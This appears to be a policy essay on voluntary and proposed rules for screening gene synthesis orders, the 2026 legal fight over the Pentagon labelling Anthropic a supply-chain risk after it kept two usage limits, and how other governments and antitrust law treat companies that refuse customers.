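Gene synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence that a customer types in or uploads. Most buyers are researchers who want a gene for an experiment. The danger is that someone could order parts of a pathogen, such as smallpox, that they could never obtain from a laboratory. In 2009 five large producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening procedure, which works roughly as follows:

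1. The company compares the ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins that the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can make the same protein.
2. If part of the order matches a listed organism, a specialist checks whether the match matters. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so most matches turn out to be innocent.
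3. The company checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether its work explains the order.
4. The company fills the order, asks for more information, or refuses. It can report a suspicious order to the authorities, and keeps records so that investigators can look back later.

Companies and governments borrowed from each other from the start. The consortium drew its database partly from states' own lists, including the Australia Group's, which member countries use for export controls on biological materials. American rules already required a licence to export some of that genetic material, but they did not require companies to check what they sold to domestic customers. In October 2010 the US health department recommended voluntary sequence and customer checks much like the consortium's.

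### Companies outside the scheme

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse can still try other companies, and a seller that doesn't screen orders can charge less than those that do. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but a specialist's time has not, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. Companies also rarely tell one another about refused orders, partly to protect customers' confidentiality, so a refused buyer can order elsewhere without the next company knowing. Several large producers have supported binding rules for these reasons.

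Membership in the consortium does not guarantee that a company's screening works. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including most of the consortium members tested. A company can therefore follow its procedure on every order and still ship material the screening is meant to stop. The researchers understood the checks well and were deliberately trying to evade them, so the result is weaker evidence of how the checks perform against a careless amateur.

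In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software often missed them. The software's makers changed it before publication, and it then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team ran the tests on computers and did not make the toxins.

### Where the DNA rules stand

The United States next tried to use its research funding to promote screening. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, starting in the spring of 2025. A supplier outside the consortium could have ignored the rules, but it would have lost American universities as customers. The framework also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

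In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make it enforceable through the terms of research grants. They missed the August deadline, and by then the old version's start date had lapsed. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen, whoever their customers are. Until Congress passes such a law, an American company that sells DNA to private buyers in the United States can choose whether to screen.

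Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. If it passes, sellers in the EU will be legally required to make the kind of checks that the consortium's members have made voluntarily since 2009.

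## When does a state punish a company for refusing?

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from supplying foreigners with its strongest models. Four months earlier it had penalised Anthropic for limiting what the American military could do with its AI. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could have bought from another supplier. Instead it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under laws Congress had passed to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal.

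### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

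The two limits existed only in the contract. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's requests to Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Microsoft had been in a similar position with Unit 8200's archive of phone calls.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions for a new deployment and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memo, which told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the memo also told them to use models free from usage policies that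 might limit lawful military work. That instruction could cover a model's trained refusals as well as its contract terms.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

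At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the military, offer Claude to their cloud customers and have invested in Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March.

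### The Pentagon's argument

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress and the courts can limit what the armed forces do. If the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons is too loose, Congress can tighten it for every supplier at once. A company that writes its own limits into a contract replaces that process with a private rule that the public cannot change and the company can reinterpret whenever it likes. Arkansas's attorney general made much the same objection to drug manufacturers.

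The Pentagon also argued that a written limit could become a veto during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that at a December meeting the company's leaders had suggested that the military call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop it. But a commander could reasonably dislike not knowing in advance whether the company would object.

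The problem is harder with AI than with other equipment. A buyer can inspect a rifle, but nobody can fully tell from a model's parameters what its maker has trained it to refuse, and each new version comes from the same maker. In upholding one of the designations in September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

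All of this justifies choosing another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. The government needed a further reason to penalise the company, and its best one concerned subcontractors. Defence firms build Claude into their own products, so Claude could remain in the Pentagon's systems even after the Pentagon stopped buying it. Lin noted that Michael's memo justifying the label had not mentioned this argument.

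### Anthropic's argument and Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for weapons that kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. The reliability concern is a maker's warning about its product, and the Pentagon could test that claim for itself. The Pentagon's point about elected officials applies most directly to the surveillance limit, which rests on a political judgement.

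In her judgment of 27 August, Lin asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, without deciding who was right on either issue. Under the First Amendment, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

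Government lawyers said the risk assessment would have been the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and no official had raised a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

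She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, two days after writing that memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying that "we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, and the White House was discussing further cooperation.

The emails are also consistent with the government using the label to win the contract terms, in which case Anthropic's refusal mattered more than its criticism. The government's own position makes this less likely. Its lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the terms would not have removed the stated risk. Whether the label was a response to criticism or to refusal matters for other companies, because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government much more clearly than a refusal to sell to it.

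Lin also found that the government had broken the statute it relied on and had denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving the company a chance to respond. A response might have helped the Pentagon assess the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company submitted unchallenged evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has it. In court the government instead cited the risk of hidden changes to future versions. Its lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

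### Why two courts are involved

The Pentagon had used two statutes, as Mayer Brown explained in March, and each has its own route to court. Anthropic sued under both on 9 March. Challenges under the second statute go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The law firm A&O Shearman describes that route as exclusive, so Lin could not rule on that designation.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
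|---|---|---|
| Source | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the designation and both announcements of 27 February | 8 April: judges refused to suspend the designation |
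| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit's April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) did not decide whether the designation was legal. The judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they sided with the military because they considered a contained financial loss to one company less serious than a court controlling how the military gets vital technology during a war. They noted that defence contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers, so this designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

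On 3 September, a week after Lin's judgment, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The section 4713 designation was still in force, so the statement was correct, although it sounded like defiance of the court.

Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld it. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

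The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Lin held that a supplier arguing openly about contract terms is not an adversary planning covert sabotage. The 2018 law, however, does not require an adversary. It does describe sabotage and other interference with a product, so the judges still had to decide whether a vendor that insists on its terms poses that kind of risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The constitutional disagreement is harder to reconcile because both courts were judging the same officials' conduct in the same week.

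On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. The warning has some force because, as Lin had observed, almost any software supplier could hide something in its next update. If that ability and a dispute over terms are enough to justify the label, many suppliers could receive it.

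The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth's post. It accepted "any lawful use" and tied the terms on the sensitive subjects to existing law and Pentagon policy. After public criticism, including an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, it announced amendments on 2 March. One provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its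 services.

The two companies' limits looked similar, but Tillipman points out that they left different people to interpret them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's refer to laws that the government interprets first. A contractor that disagrees with the government's interpretation will usually wait months or years for an answer. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's limits gives the government more room, because information about Americans could turn up as a by-product of some other task.

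OpenAI, however, kept more technical control. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, and that it could operate and update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Anthropic had no such control over the models it delivered. OpenAI's arrangement therefore gave it more means to interfere during an operation, which suggests that the Pentagon cared less about interference than about who had the final word. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they did not get to make operational decisions.

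Google's Gemini models were among the replacements for Claude. Google had dropped its pledge against weapons and surveillance work a year before the dispute, and Hegseth's memo required an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts, including Google's. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause for its own contracts.

### What the refusal achieved

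Anthropic kept both limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. By June, the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, including OpenAI and Google, and officials described the disruption as minimal, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In September, it expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The original order had allowed 180 days from early March, so the move ran about a month late.

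The military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after Trump had told agencies to stop using it. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so much that the government would have used its powers to keep access if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. This is the best evidence that Claude was hard to replace. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon wanted Claude for either forbidden use at the time, or that it now uses another company's model for either.

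The dispute did little to change the Pentagon's conduct, but it probably influenced OpenAI's contract. The contract's clause on domestic surveillance followed a public outcry that Anthropic's refusal had started.

The penalty's effect on Anthropic is harder to measure, because Lin blocked its broadest parts within a month. More than 100 worried business customers contacted the company, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The lost agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue had been about $5 billion the previous autumn. Losing the agreement was therefore a weak threat, but a ban on dealing with any military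 supplier could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies it depends on.

### China's Unreliable Entity List

China has a law for punishing foreign companies that refuse to deal with Chinese ones. It announced the Unreliable Entity List in May 2019, two weeks after the United States put the telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List. Officials said that year that the list targeted firms that cut off Chinese companies for non-commercial reasons. Under the rules, published in September 2020, China can list a foreign company for endangering its sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list one that violates normal market principles by cutting off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against it, if this seriously damages the Chinese company's interests.

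China's commerce ministry can bar a listed company from trading with China or investing there, refuse its staff entry and impose fines. It can also set a deadline for the company to correct its conduct, and remove the company from the list if it complies. Chinese firms can apply for permission to keep dealing with a listed company.

Most of the early listings punished companies for sales. The first two companies listed, in February 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary, which had sold weapons to Taiwan. On 4 February 2025 Beijing used the second ground against two American companies outside the arms trade: PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines.

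The ministry had been investigating PVH since September 2024 on suspicion of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars them from the United States unless the importer can prove otherwise. PVH could perhaps have used the cotton in clothes it sold in China, but with clothes for its American shops, it could not satisfy both governments.

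Both listings came on the day new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, so the trade dispute probably influenced the timing as much as anything the companies had done. A month later China banned Illumina from selling sequencing machines to the country. It lifted the ban in November 2025 under a trade truce between the two governments.

Anthropic's ownership test seems to fit the second ground closely, because it excludes Chinese-owned companies whatever they do. But the list punishes companies by taking away their trade with China, and Anthropic does not offer Claude there. PVH has shops and suppliers in China, so it is much easier to hurt.

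The European Union also restricts some refusals. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, including those on Iran. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, Deutsche Telekom ended its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank, Bank Melli, without giving a reason. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European companies can still drop Iranian customers, but that a company must prove it had another reason if the evidence suggests it was obeying the American sanctions.

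### American antiboycott rules

American law also penalises some refusals made in support of a foreign boycott. Congress passed the main rules in 1977, in response to the Arab League's boycott of Israel, and BIS enforces them. They forbid American companies, and foreign affiliates they control, to support a foreign government's boycott of a country friendly to the United States. Such support includes refusing to do business, discriminating, and supplying information about dealings with the boycotted country.

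If a ministry in a boycotting country orders pumps from an American manufacturer and asks it to certify that no parts come from Israel, the manufacturer must not do so, though it may state where the parts do come from. It must also report the request to BIS, even if it turns down the order. These antiboycott rules do not apply if the manufacturer itself decides not to sell pumps to the Israeli army because its employees object, since it is then not supporting a foreign government's boycott. They also did not apply when Microsoft made its own decision to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

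Many American states go further and refuse contracts to companies that boycott Israel, whatever their motive. The Arkansas Times, a newspaper, sued when it had to pledge not to boycott Israel to keep selling advertisements to a state college. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against it, holding that a company's decisions about what to buy are not in themselves speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Lin's judgment does not contradict this, because she protected Anthropic's public criticism and left the government free to drop the company as a supplier. But together the two rulings give a company less protection if it refuses quietly than if it publicly explains why.

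Texas has used the same method on behalf of gun sellers. A 2021 law bars many public contracts with companies that discriminate against the firearms industry. The bank Citigroup had required its retail clients to restrict gun sales, for example by not selling to anyone under 21. In 2023 the state attorney general's office decided that this was discrimination and shut the bank out of most of the state's municipal bond business. Citigroup dropped the policy in June 2025, citing new laws and federal pressure. As with Sandvine, a company changed its rules because a government controlled something it wanted, though this time the rules became looser.

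### Why rivals cannot simply agree to refuse

Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." If every leading AI company had refused the same two uses, Hegseth would have had nobody to switch to. But if the companies had agreed with each other to refuse, they could have broken the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade.

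A company acting alone has wide freedom to refuse customers. In the Colgate case of 1919, the US Supreme Court held that a seller with no aim of creating a monopoly may choose its own customers and announce in advance whom it will refuse. Competitors who agree to refuse a customer can break antitrust law. In the Klor's case of 1959, the Court held that manufacturers and a large store could not jointly cut off a small appliance shop, even though the shop's customers could easily buy elsewhere.

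Good intentions are a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped defending poor clients until the city raised their fees, although higher fees might well have improved the clients' representation.

But those lawyers wanted more money, while AI companies that refused surveillance work would be giving it up. In 1982, the Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county because their aims were political. A refusal agreed by the main AI companies would fall somewhere between these cases, so they could not be sure of winning in court. The risk would be greater if the companies gained commercially, for example if the refusal harmed a smaller competitor that wanted the work.

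Companies can still adopt the same rule separately, as the makers of execution drugs did. They can lobby Congress together for a law that binds all of them. They can also agree on a common way of checking orders and let each company decide whom to refuse, which is close to what the gene synthesis companies do. A government can solve the problem more directly by asking every seller to hold back, as the State Department did with aircraft makers in 1938, but this option is unavailable when the government is the customer.
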